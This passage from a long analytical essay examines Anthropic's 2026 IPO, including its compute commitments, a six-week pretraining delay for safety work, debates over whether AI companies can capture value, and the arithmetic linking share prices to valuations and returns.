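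The commitments therefore require much less than the vision does. AI wouldn't need to affect the economy more than electricity did for Anthropic to meet them, but Anthropic would have to double its revenue soon and then sustain it despite competition. The timing is demanding because half of the commitments fall before the end of 2030, and electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity noticeably. If AI's benefits arrive as slowly, Anthropic could be right about AI's effect on the economy and still have ordered its chips too early.

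### The November training delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei says that no security or safety incident prompted the decision, in a passage that *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full.

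Six weeks of the coming year's committed compute costs about $8 billion, and Anthropic owes this whether or not it trains a new model. The delay will cost far less than that, because Anthropic can use the chips for other work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining but not to the rest of Anthropic's research. Customers can also still use the current models. Anthropic was so short of capacity in the third quarter that it rented $5.0 billion of extra compute at high prices, and chips freed by the delay could replace some of it.

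One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have used the time and compute to refine them anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. But Anthropic did give up some work on advancing its models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from that work to safety projects.

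Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, a decision described in the same essay that could affect revenue sooner. If customers pay for the best model available, each month without a new one gives rivals a chance to win them over, while Anthropic's payments to suppliers continue. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He uses the same view of competition to justify reserving so much compute.

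Longer delays would be much harder to reconcile with the contracts. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. At the average rate for late 2027 to 2030, each year of slowdown would cost Anthropic about $117 billion in committed compute. Anthropic could use that capacity to serve its existing models, but it ordered much of the capacity to train and run better ones.

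Amodei wants laws that could impose such delays. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He also writes that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft would still require it to pay at least $276 billion, because stopping for safety reasons is not a breach by the supplier.

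## Who would collect the gains

In the prospectus's vision, AI will transform the economy and Anthropic will profit from it. But AI can transform the economy without Anthropic profiting. Air travel changed how the world does business, yet airlines typically keep only 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit, often too little to give investors an adequate return.

Narayanan and Kapur give those airline margins in *Up the Stack*, an essay on the business of AI. They expect AI to be as transformative as the industrial revolution, so they largely share Anthropic's economic vision. But they doubt that AI companies can keep even a small percentage of the value by selling access to their models.

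### Must Anthropic win alone?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, thinks the sentence from Reuters understated the bet. He argues that the share sale makes no sense if Anthropic is a peer of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In his view, a buyer has to believe that Anthropic alone will matter more than industrialization, because it is about to win a race to build a "godlike super intelligence" that takes over the world.

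The investor Gavin Baker said Amodei had suggested that Anthropic might one day be the only private company left. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, reports that an Anthropic researcher flatly denied this and that Amodei did not directly address it in his response. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what Anthropic believes.

Gruber's argument can be checked with arithmetic. *Welcome to Anthropic's IPO* (Baker, 2026) reports that the November share price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. If a mature company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, a common rule of thumb, Anthropic would need about $75 billion in yearly profit to justify that price. With a profit margin of 25%, it would need $300 billion of revenue, less than 1% of the $40 trillion that knowledge workers earn.

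Investors who must wait ten years for those profits, and who want a return of 10% a year, would need Anthropic to earn more, about $195 billion on revenue of $780 billion. If AI did half of all knowledge work at a tenth of the wage, its sellers would take in $2 trillion, and Anthropic would need 39% of that. This is a very large share, but OpenAI, Google and other sellers would still have the remaining 61%.

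At a 5% margin, the same profit would require $3.9 trillion of revenue, almost twice the $2 trillion market. Gruber's claim that Anthropic must win alone is therefore wrong if several AI companies can earn high margins at once, but close to right if they can't.

### What innovators have usually kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that between 1948 and 2001 innovators captured about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations. Nearly all the rest went to customers, mainly through lower prices.

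The table applies his 2.2% to the three scenarios from Anthropic's economists, in which AI raises American output by 2030. It generously assumes that the whole world, with output of $120 trillion a year, gains as much as the United States.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in yearly output | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32% |
| Value of the gain | $1.9 trillion | $10 trillion | $38 trillion |
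| Innovators' profit at 2.2% | $42 billion | $219 billion | $845 billion |
| Share of that profit Anthropic would need to earn $75 billion | 178% | 34% | 9% |

In the extreme scenario, Anthropic could justify its price with less than a tenth of the innovators' profit, even though that profit would be a very small share of the total gains. In the modest scenario, even all of the innovators' profit would not justify the price, and Anthropic would have to share that profit with chip designers, cloud companies and other laboratories.

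The calculation is rough. Nordhaus's figure is an average across many innovations, including ones that competitors could copy freely, and companies with a strong market position have kept far more than the average. The figure also counts only profit above the ordinary return on capital, so Anthropic's total profit could be somewhat higher. But the calculation shows why the size of the transformation matters so much to a company that may keep little of the gains.

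### Investors in railroads, electricity and the internet

James Watt and his business partner Matthew Boulton held the patent on their steam engine for decades. Forward Future cites them as innovators whose invention created great value for other people. The patent expired in 1800, about 30 years before steam began to add much to British growth.

American railroads were a good investment at first. Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimated return of 15% a year on railroad capital through 1860. That estimate includes indirect returns, so the owners presumably received less. Once the network had caught up with demand, competition reduced profits and many railroad companies went bankrupt.

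Samuel Insull's group of electric utilities, one of the country's largest, collapsed under its debts in 1932, just after the decade in which electricity contributed most to American growth. The collapse ruined many small investors, but the power stations kept running and customers continued to benefit.

During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Prices crashed, and Narayanan and Kapur put the loss of stock market value at roughly $2 trillion. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Amazon lost more than 90% of its value but later became one of the world's most valuable companies. Google did not sell shares to the public until 2004. Someone who correctly predicted in 1999 that the internet would change the economy could still lose most of their money by buying the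 wrong company or selling the right one too early.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapur, thinks regulation was the main reason that railroads, electric utilities and telecom companies could not keep more of the value they created. If he is right, these precedents are weaker evidence of how much AI companies could keep, because no regulator sets their prices.

Narayanan and Kapur found two partial exceptions among the six industries they studied. Cloud companies keep customers through spending commitments, fees for moving data out, and services that are hard to replace. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips. Both businesses need enormous capital, as AI does, and both earn high profits.

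### How competition could remove the profit

AI companies bill much of their business by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. If two laboratories offer equally good models that each cost $2 per million tokens to run, and one charges $10, the other can take its customers by charging $9. The undercutting continues until both charge $2. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two competitors are enough to eliminate the profit.

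Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit the theory unusually well. The leading models perform similarly, their makers have similar costs, and software that routes requests between models makes switching easy. Airlines and railroads had some routes to themselves, but any AI company can serve almost any customer.

The example understates the danger to Anthropic, because the $2 covers the cost of running a model but not of developing it. Parekh reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $14.60 of every $100 of revenue on serving paying customers and about $60 on research and development. Prices that covered only the cost of serving customers would leave no money to develop the next model.

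Narayanan and Kapur also argue that volume can't make up for thin margins. The industry may invest $4 trillion to $8 trillion in infrastructure by the early 2030s. Recovering that over five years from a 5% net margin would take $16 trillion to $32 trillion of revenue a year, and the upper figure is about a quarter of the world economy. This estimate is probably far too high, because companies subtract the cost of their equipment, spread over its life, before they calculate net profit. If equipment made up half of all costs, revenue of about $1.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion a year would recover the investment and leave a 5% net margin.

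The theory also assumes that sellers can serve everyone who wants to buy. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the third quarter, and a seller with no spare capacity has little reason to cut its prices. Narayanan and Kapur expect such shortages to be temporary.

Cheaper competitors already exist, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Three theses on AI value capture*, a May 2026 essay by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, compares the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens, with Claude Opus 4.6, at $25. The essay argues that cheaper models limit what the leading laboratories can charge, because customers will switch if the price gap becomes too wide.

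The limit was evidently loose in May, since many businesses were paying about 22 times the cheaper model's price for Claude. Paying more can be sensible. If a programming job uses a million output tokens, the cheaper model saves $23.85, but 15 extra minutes of corrections by a programmer who costs $100 an hour would add $25.

The economist Dean Baker expects cheaper AI to be good enough for the vast majority of businesses and individuals. He goes too far in saying that Chinese models rival Anthropic's best, since they remain some months behind. But a company doesn't need the best model to sort its emails, and cheap models can handle more tasks each year.

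Anthropic also faces rivals at its own level. In June, *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* (Newcomer and Dotan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering cutting its token prices as competition increased. Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. If that is right, customers compare models and move their spending within months.

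Buyers also move quickly to new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the previous six months. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, considers this figure important because each expensive generation has to attract enough new demand to pay for itself. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, describes a "rapid race against churn". The figure is also evidence against the Bertrand story for now, since buyers who saw all models as equal would not hurry to the newest. Anthropic can charge for having a more advanced model, but it has to keep spending on new ones to stay ahead.

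Staying ahead of competitors can use up everything a company earns from an invention. The British company EMI invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, and its chief engineer won a Nobel Prize in 1979. By 1980, according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, EMI needed rescuing because it had spent all its scanner revenue on keeping its lead. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading AI model has risen about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would rise almost 14-fold in three years.

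### DeLong and Smith

The economists Brad DeLong and Noah Smith disagreed on this question in November 2026. DeLong saw coding agents as the one proven paying business in AI and expected the big platform companies to give the rest away. Smith expected firms to tie themselves closely to one of the leading laboratories.

DeLong's view makes sense for companies such as Google that have other profits to protect. Such a company can afford to lose money on free AI if the AI keeps people using its ad-funded search engine. A company that sells only AI can't match a price of zero for long.

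In June, DeLong (2026) had made a broader case in *Inference Is Unlikely to Ever Be a Low Marginal Cost Operational Node*, arguing that the Anthropic and OpenAI share sales "ought to fail". Inference means running a trained model for users. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer, which is how Microsoft became so profitable, but each answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. DeLong therefore expected the large profits to go to the owners of chip factories, data centers and power plants. He also thought open-weight models were close enough in quality to turn AI into a commodity.

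Anthropic's accounts contradict part of this. DeLong believed that the laboratories' costs for inference and refining their models rose roughly in line with revenue. In the first half of 2026, the cost of serving Anthropic's customers rose by 135% while its revenue rose by about 1,300%, according to Kahn. That cost fell in a year from $88 to $14.60 per $100 of revenue.

The resulting gross margin, about 85%, makes the business look better than it is because, as Parekh notes, it excludes the computing used by non-paying users and the fees cloud companies charge for selling Claude. Some analysts put a fuller figure in the low 60s. Enterprise software companies have sustained margins of 75% or more for decades, so Anthropic is somewhere between a software company and the utility DeLong describes.

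DeLong also doubted that AI agents could work without constant supervision. He quoted a calculation in which an agent that gets each step right 85% of the time finishes a ten-step job only 20% of the time. The arithmetic is correct, but the completion rate rises quickly as accuracy improves. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the same job 90% of the time.

Neither point answers DeLong's argument about competition. If inference becomes cheaper for every company, as he says it does, customers will receive most of the saving unless something stops them from switching providers.

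One possible reason is Smith's expectation that firms will commit to one laboratory. His Noahpinion post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* gives another. Criminals who could break into banks with the best AI model would pay a great deal for it, so the banks have to pay for a model at least as good. For most work, a buyer can save money by using the second-best model, but that model may be worthless against an attacker. Banks would have to keep paying even if the laboratories kept their best models away from criminals, because defenders would still need to find weaknesses before attackers did.

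This account is convincing for one market, but it doesn't explain why an insurer would pay a premium to have claims summarized. Smith also has a financial stake in the outcome. He disclosed in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich* (2026) that he had bought Anthropic shares on their first day of trading.

### Two big customers and three big partners

According to Reuters, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that two customers had supplied about $1.1 billion, nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. It also warned that many of its largest clients had no long-term contracts. Gruber took this as a sign that the revenue was precarious.

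That risk has probably fallen. The same $1.1 billion would be about 3% of the roughly $35 billion that Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. The two customers may have increased their spending since, but more than 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year, up from just over 950 a year earlier, and about 250 spend at least $10 million.

Anthropic has grown more dependent on the large cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft's marketplaces handled 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. At the end of June, they accounted for 58% of the money that customers owed Anthropic, according to Lorica. The buyers are thousands of separate businesses, so Anthropic would not lose them all at once. But the three cloud companies, which are also its suppliers and rivals, take a cut of each sale.

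Kedrosky compares the cloud companies' position with Microsoft's in the 1990s, when Microsoft hobbled competitors whose products ran on Windows. A cloud company could similarly favor its own models in its marketplace or raise its fees.

Owning Anthropic shares gives these companies a reason to keep it in business, but little reason to charge it less. If a supplier that owned 10% of Anthropic charged it an extra $1 billion, the supplier would gain the full $1 billion and lose only about $100 million through its shares.

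Anthropic has limited its partners' formal power. It says in its October filing that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its Class N shares, which generally have no vote. The partners' influence comes from contracts and computing capacity instead.

### The case for lasting profit

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI, was far more optimistic than DeLong. In July it said that Anthropic's pricing power and margins could make it the first company worth $6 trillion, and forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter. DeLong said the forecast assumed very fast revenue growth, sharply higher gross margins, and costs that grow much more slowly than revenue.

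Rijo notes that Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for that quarter included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast was reasonable for the underlying business. The assumption about costs was less accurate, because spending on compute rose faster than revenue.

Byrne Hobart, who writes the finance newsletter The Diff, replies more directly to Gruber. In *Understanding Anthropic*, Hobart (2026) argues that an industry that needs a lot of capital can support several big companies in roughly the same business. The world's most valuable companies once included several oil companies and three American carmakers. Today, three cloud computing companies each have more than 10% of the market. Social networks and search engines tend to have a single winner because they need less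 capital and have strong advantages of scale.

This supports the view that Anthropic could prosper beside OpenAI and Google. But several large airlines, which also need a lot of capital, have survived for decades on thin margins. The cloud companies are a better precedent for Anthropic than the airlines only if Anthropic can find its own ways to keep customers.

Hobart also argues that Anthropic earns money when a customer writes a program with Claude Code, and can earn more each time someone runs it. Some of these programs, such as a trip planner or a tool that sorts email, use AI themselves. The heaviest business users of Claude Code, those at the 95th percentile, spend about 20 times as much a month as business users who don't use it.

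Those later payments are less secure than the first. A company may want the best model to write its trip planner and a cheap one to run it, and switching models usually takes only a small edit. Lorica also expects much other office work to create less extra demand than programming does.

Azhar (2026) makes the most ambitious case in *What Anthropic is really listing*. He thinks AI companies might collect a "permanent tithe on the economy", because most of the value of large American companies now lies in assets such as software, patents and data, which AI can help to create. As evidence, he shows that share prices in an industry reacted when Anthropic announced a product that encroached on it. If software companies' shares fall on such news, investors expect AI to reduce their profits, but that doesn't show that Anthropic will collect the lost profits, which could go to customers as lower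 prices. A literal tithe, 10% of the value created, would be more than four times the share Nordhaus estimates.

A laboratory could pull ahead if its models improved with use. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say Google beat Microsoft in search this way, because more searches improved its results and better results brought more searches. They think coding might work similarly, and describe AI that improves itself as the extreme case. They doubt the pattern would hold in other fields, because the most useful data stays with customers, whose contracts usually bar the laboratories from training on it. Anthropic's plan depends on self-improvement, but its leading rivals are attempting the same thing.

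Narayanan and Kapur consider a runaway lead highly implausible. They expect the laboratories to avoid becoming commodity suppliers by selling more than models. Claude Code is an early example, since a programming team that has built its routines around it will find it harder to replace than a model. Anthropic went further in June with Claude Tag, which is designed to work more like a colleague than a tool.

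An AI worker of this kind would learn how a company makes decisions, who knows what, and which written rules people ignore. The company would lose that knowledge if it replaced the worker, so the worker's maker could set the price well above the cost of running it. Selling AI workers would also give Anthropic access to payrolls, and so to the $40 trillion. Narayanan and Kapur expect companies to resist AI workers more than any other AI product because replacing them would mean losing what they had learned. A company that foresees this problem can refuse to hire an AI worker unless it can take the accumulated knowledge to a competing supplier.

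## What investors paid for the vision

A long-term buyer of Anthropic's shares profits only if AI creates large gains and Anthropic keeps enough of them, so the share price is some evidence of how investors judged the vision. In the first two weeks of trading, the company's market value ranged from about $1.3 trillion to more than $2.1 trillion.

### From $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

The Financial Times reported in August that Anthropic could seek a valuation of at least $2 trillion, more than twice the $965 billion at which it had raised money in May.

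Expectations fell after 14 October, when Anthropic met prospective investors in San Francisco and showed them third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. That was 45% more than in the second quarter, when revenue had grown by more than 140%. The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reported that some attendees now expected the company to restrain its target. Reuters, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, wrote that attendees discussed a valuation of around $1.5 trillion and that some were disappointed by the slower growth.

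Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in three months, and its third-quarter revenue annualized to about $67 billion. But Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, thought Wall Street probably expected annualized revenue of at least $80 billion, and hoped for more than $105 billion by the end of the year. *Anthropic估值预期承压* (Yang, 2026), a Wallstreetcn article, reports Favuzza's view and adds that OpenAI was competing with lower prices. Anthropic also expected to lose revenue from customers who had been using Claude's output to train their own models.

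Blodget (2026) was gloomier in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimating that the company's monthly revenue barely grew from July to September. Anthropic added $5.2 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second. Flat monthly revenue is compatible with 45% quarterly growth. For example, if a company earns $3.0 billion in April, $3.8 billion in May and $4.8 billion in June, its second-quarter revenue is $11.6 billion. If it then earns $5.6 billion in each of the next three months, its third-quarter revenue is $16.8 billion, which is 45% higher, even though its monthly revenue did not grow after July.

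Growth seems to have recovered in October. The research firm Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. Third-quarter revenue annualized to about $68 billion, so much of that increase probably came after September. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

After learning one quarter's revenue, investors lowered the price they were discussing from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. The change had little to do with industrialization or electricity.

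### The offer price and the two share counts

When Anthropic set its range of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November, valuations of the company in news reports ranged from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, traced the difference to the share count each report used. The lower valuations used the count in the filing. The higher ones were fully diluted, meaning they also included shares Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options.

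At $78 a share, a valuation of $1.405 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. The fully diluted figure is better for judging what buyers paid, because they will have to split any future profits with the holders of the extra shares it includes.

Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise both the price and the size of the sale. On 17 November it still planned to sell 825 million shares, for about $61 billion at the middle of its price range. The next day Anthropic (2026) announced a sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

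About $2 billion of the $81.3 billion went to existing shareholders who sold shares. The banks later used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion.

Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price in the private placement. Anthropic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of TSMC. They all make chips or rent out computing capacity, so they gain when Anthropic spends more on compute. Google, Microsoft and Broadcom will get some of their money back as payments under contracts Anthropic has already signed. These purchases are therefore weaker evidence of the shares' value than a pension fund's would be.

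### Two weeks of trading

The table converts share prices into valuations using 18 billion shares.

| Date | Share price | Approximate value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November, price range | $70–78 | $1.26–1.40 trillion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | $1.49 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion |
| 19 November, close | just above $97 | $1.75 trillion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion |
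| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion |
| 3 December, during trading | $118.86 | $2.14 trillion |

In *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data*, Wilkins (2026) wrote in mid-October that once-faithful backers doubted Anthropic could ever reach a $2 trillion valuation. The company reached it with its first trade, less than five weeks later. In *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, Constantin (2026) notes that the opening jump beat the 27% suggested by unofficial trading before the listing.

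The shares had lost half of the jump by the end of the day. They closed up 17%, slightly less than SpaceX's 19% first-day gain in June and close to the long-run average for American IPOs. The timing was poor because major American share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*.

Anthropic's shares fell below the offer price the following week, and a poor market doesn't explain the fall. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, observed that shares in companies supplying AI infrastructure were surging at the time, and pointed instead to the supply of Anthropic shares and to its governance, under which a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

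The shares then recovered, rising about 11% on Friday 27 November and almost 16% on the following Monday, when the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) describes Monday's close as the first above $100. Also that Monday, Amodei announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model, and the shares kept rising afterward.

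Anthropic's shares reached a new high of $118.86 on 3 December. *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, valued the company at $1.57 trillion at that price. That figure implies about 13.2 billion shares, so it excludes shares Anthropic may issue later. With those included, investors were valuing Anthropic at more than the $2 trillion that had seemed too high in October.

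Anthropic's value rose by about $800 billion from its low to its high in less than two weeks. A price that changes so much so quickly can't be a precise estimate of what AI will do over several decades.

### How much of the price was for future growth

Cape Fear Advisors tried to separate what buyers paid for Anthropic's existing business from what they paid for growth. It valued Anthropic's current revenue as if a large, established technology company earned it, and treated the rest of the price as payment for growth.

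In its October filing, Anthropic gave third-quarter revenue only as a ratio, 86 times its revenue of $197 million in the last quarter of 2024. That comes to about $16.9 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized, and the November amendment confirmed it. On 26 October, investors were paying 8.36 times yearly revenue for Alphabet, Google's parent company, and 6.66 times for Meta.

| | At Alphabet's multiple | At Meta's multiple |
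|---|---|---|
| Value of $67.8 billion of revenue | $567 billion | $452 billion |
| Growth not yet earned, at a price of $1.5 trillion | $933 billion (62.2%) | $1,048 billion (69.9%) |
| Growth not yet earned, at a price of $2 trillion | $1,433 billion (71.7%) | $1,548 billion (77.4%) |

Cape Fear Advisors rounds the last row down to between 71% and 77%. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's revenue would have to reach between $179 billion and $225 billion to fill the gap. Anthropic's reported sales target of nearly $200 billion a year by about 2030 is within that range.

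Google's buyers in 2004 paid much less for future growth. The same calculation gives an unearned share ranging from below zero, meaning that existing revenue alone would have justified more than the price, to 19%. Facebook is a closer precedent, at 56% to 65% in 2012. Its shares lost more than half their value within four months, then rose more than tenfold over the following years. A large unearned share is therefore not a sign that buyers have overpaid, though Facebook's growth had to justify only about $50 billion, compared with roughly $1 trillion for Anthropic. SpaceX's buyers in June paid for even more growth than Anthropic's, at 91% to 92% of the price.

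These comparisons make paying for growth look better than it is, because Cape Fear Advisors drew most of them from American technology companies that later passed $1 trillion and included no companies that listed at high prices and then failed.

The choice of multiples matters more, because Alphabet and Meta are mature companies and investors usually price fast-growing ones on the revenue they expect over the next year. *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, an investor's blog post from May, put Palantir at 49 times next year's revenue and Cloudflare at 23 times, although both were growing far more slowly than Anthropic. Anthropic's offer price looks cheap by that standard, but Palantir's price also depends on growth that may not happen, so the comparison can't establish what Anthropic is worth.

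However, Alphabet and Meta keep roughly a third or more of their revenue as operating profit, while Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue also includes the fees that cloud marketplaces keep, which it records as an expense. A dollar of Anthropic's revenue is therefore worth less to shareholders today than a dollar of Alphabet's, but the method values them equally.

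The method also leaves out cash. After the share sale Anthropic had about $250 billion, a sixth of the $1.5 trillion price. Subtracting it would reduce the unearned share to about half, but that figure would be too low, since Anthropic needs the money for its computing commitments.

### Next year's revenue and the ten-year return

Whether the price was reasonable depends heavily on revenue over the next four quarters. Cape Fear Advisors projects $82 billion on its low path and $193 billion on its high path, and simple growth assumptions reproduce both figures.

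Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, about a third of its earlier rate. If growth keeps falling to a third of its previous rate each quarter, the next four rates are about 15%, 5%, 2% and 0.5%. Quarterly revenue then levels off just below $21 billion and totals about $82 billion for the year. If growth instead stays at 47% a quarter, quarterly revenue reaches $78 billion by the fourth quarter and totals $193 billion for the year.

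Neither path looks likely. Sacra's estimate for the end of October equals $20 billion a quarter, so the low path would require growth to stop almost at once. The high path requires about $25 billion in the last quarter of 2026, and 47% growth becomes harder to sustain as the company gets larger. Parekh notes that Anthropic expects its own growth to slow, possibly by a lot.

The return then follows from this formula:

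yearly return = (revenue in ten years × multiple / price paid)^(1/10) − 1

Cape Fear Advisors assumes that, after the next year, revenue grows at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. Its published returns imply that revenue grows about four and a half times over the rest of the period. On the low path, revenue reaches roughly $370 billion in ten years. At the multiples of Meta and Alphabet, Anthropic would then be worth $2.5 trillion to $3.1 trillion. On the high path, revenue reaches about $880 billion and Anthropic would be worth $5.9 trillion to $7.3 trillion.

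The table extends the calculation to the offer price, the price on 3 December, and a middle path in which quarterly revenue grows by about 28%.

| Price of the whole company | Next year's revenue $82 billion | $130 billion | $193 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | 5.2–7.5% a year | 10.1–12.6% | 14.7–17.2% |
| $2 trillion | 2.2–4.5% | 7.0–9.4% | 11.4–13.9% |
| $2.14 trillion (3 December) | 1.5–3.8% | 6.3–8.7% | 10.6–13.1% |

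On every path in the table, people who got shares at $83 would at least match the roughly 5% return on U.S. government bonds, while those who bought on 3 December would do worse than the bonds on the low path. If revenue grew at the pace of Amazon's best ten years, the later buyers would earn 6.4% to 8.8% a year at $2 trillion, even on the low path.

The table is less reassuring than it looks, because every cell assumes an excellent decade after next year, and few companies have ever matched Alphabet's. The formula also assumes that Anthropic becomes as profitable as Alphabet or Meta, since investors would not otherwise pay the same multiple of revenue. If price competition kept its margins thin, the multiple could be 2 instead of 7 or 8, and a buyer at $1.5 trillion would lose money on the low and middle paths.

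### Supply, retail buyers and index funds

Part of the price came from the limited supply of shares rather than from anyone's forecast. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares, about 9% of the company's total. Lock-up agreements stop most insiders from selling for a time after an IPO, so a fairly small group of eager buyers can set the price of the whole company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of the sale that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

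More shares can be sold as the lock-ups expire. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) lists those expirations and insider sales among the factors that could decide whether the shares stay above $100. Earlier investors have good reason to sell some of their holdings. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that those holdings would be worth about 17.5 times what the investors paid if the company were worth $2 trillion.

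*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors. Many of them know Claude as a product and may have bought shares because they like it.

Index funds buy a company's shares when it joins the index they follow, whatever the price, and other traders may buy earlier to sell to them. *Anthropic's $965 Billion Valuation Rests on a Revenue Curve* reported that index providers were rewriting their rules to accommodate Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. How much this added to the price is unknown.

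### What a buyer has to believe

Even if only careful forecasters had set the price, it would not show whether they believed the vision. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that Anthropic will be worth $10 trillion in today's money and a 90% chance that it will be worth about $560 billion. The average is $1.5 trillion, so the investor can reasonably pay the offer price while thinking the vision will probably fail.

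A buyer can also do well if AI matters less than electricity did. On the middle path, Anthropic's revenue reaches about $590 billion in ten years, and someone who bought at the offer price earns 10% to 13% a year. If Anthropic has a third of the AI market by then and customers gain twice what they pay, the total gain from AI is about $3.5 trillion a year, or 3% of today's world output. That adds 0.3 percentage points to annual growth over the ten years, about half of what electricity added between 1899 and 1929 and slightly less than steam added at its peak.

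The same revenue is also consistent with a far larger effect. Nordhaus found that innovators usually capture only 2.2% of the total benefits of their innovations as profit. If that holds for Anthropic, and it keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit, its products alone would produce benefits of $6.7 trillion a year. With rivals included, the total would be about $20 trillion, or 17% of today's world output. AI would then have added about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth for a decade, slightly more than computers and the internet did during their boom.

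## How commentators judged the prospectus

The share price doesn't show whether buyers believed Anthropic's vision, but commentators were more explicit about the prospectus. *The Gospel According to Anthropic* (Eskow, 2026), an essay for the progressive magazine The Nation, quotes the sentence behind the Reuters comparison. In the public filing, Anthropic predicts that abundant AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy", with effects "greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet".

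The comparison is Anthropic's own, and the company kept it when it published the prospectus, presumably in October. Eskow does not say which version he read. The sentence begins with "We believe", which legally makes it an opinion, but it is firmer than the passage on growth, where Anthropic wrote only that AI "could" raise growth rates. The word "rapidly" makes the claim bolder still, because steam took about 80 years to have its main effect on growth and electricity took about 40.

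Eskow asks whether AI is supposed to outdo each of those technologies or all of them put together, and thinks the claim is too grandiose for the answer to matter. But the answer affects how long AI would take to meet the claim. The total gains from industrialization (about 120%), electricity (18%) and information technology (42%) compound to about 270%. If AI added two percentage points a year to growth, it would pass industrialization alone in about 40 years and the combined total in about 66. Combining figures from different countries and centuries is crude, but the result suggests that Anthropic should be held only to the claim that AI will outdo each technology separately.

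### Etzler's paradise at $20 a share

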